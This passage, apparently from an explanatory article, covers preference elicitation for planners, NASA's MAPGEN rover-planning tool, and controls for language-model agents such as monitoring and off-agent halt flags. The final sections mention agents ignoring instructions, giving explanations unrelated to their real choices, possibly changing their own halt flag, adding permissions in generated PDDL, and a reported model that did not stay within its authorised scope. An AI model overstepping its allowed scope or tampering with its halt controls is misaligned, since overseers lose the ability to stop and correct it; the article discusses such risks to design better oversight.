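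On grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, the algorithm needed between 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an older method, which infers a new reward from the stated one, usually broke at least one expectation per task. A program answered the questions instead of people, and the algorithm had the user's model from the start. Obtaining that model is probably the hardest part in practice.

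### Planning together on Mars

MAPGEN is an example of these controls in use under real deadlines. From 2004, NASA staff used it to plan each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* describes it as a mission-critical system that was still in use after more than two years.

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how an operator used software to plan a rover's activities. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than the rover could carry out, and the operator then built a plan and defended it at an approval meeting. The operator could have the software plan everything, add a few selected observations, or place one near a chosen time. The operator could also drag an activity to a new time, and the software would move others to keep all the constraints satisfied.

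The "plan everything" option scheduled a nearly optimal number of observations, but operators rarely used it. They couldn't explain the structure of its plans at the meeting, and the plans ignored preferences that nobody had put into the model. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time, which produced similar plans that they understood.

When an activity didn't fit, MAPGEN could display a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but this set sometimes contained hundreds. Grouping related constraints typically made it about ten times shorter. The clearest lesson for the system's builders, Bresina and colleagues, was that it needed better explanations, especially of why something was impossible. Operators could already change any part of a plan, but under time pressure they needed to know which part to change.

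### Language-model agents

A developer can change a language-model agent's instructions in the middle of a task, but this gives less control than replacing a planner's goal. A planner may return only plans that satisfy its goal condition, whereas an instruction only influences what a language model writes. In the tests with email and calendars, for example, models often ignored the instruction to ask about ambiguous requests. An operator also has no file in which to look up the model's current goal or what it expects a tool to do. If the operator asks why it chose an action, the model generates an answer that may not describe what led to the choice.

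Most of the remaining controls are outside the model. Developers can remove a tool or enforce policy rules on tool calls. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring during the run reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent, but they note that such monitoring provides guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

A halt can work the same way, with a program that checks an "enabled" flag before every tool call. The design rule is harder to apply here because a tool that runs arbitrary commands has no list of effects to scan, and one of those commands might change the flag. The flag should therefore be on a system the agent's tools can't reach. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which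 hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

When a language model writes PDDL for a planner, an operator regains some control because they can read the goal and delete actions before the planner starts. But the language model might also write a restart schema because robots usually have one, so a program should scan the generated files for anything that adds a permission.
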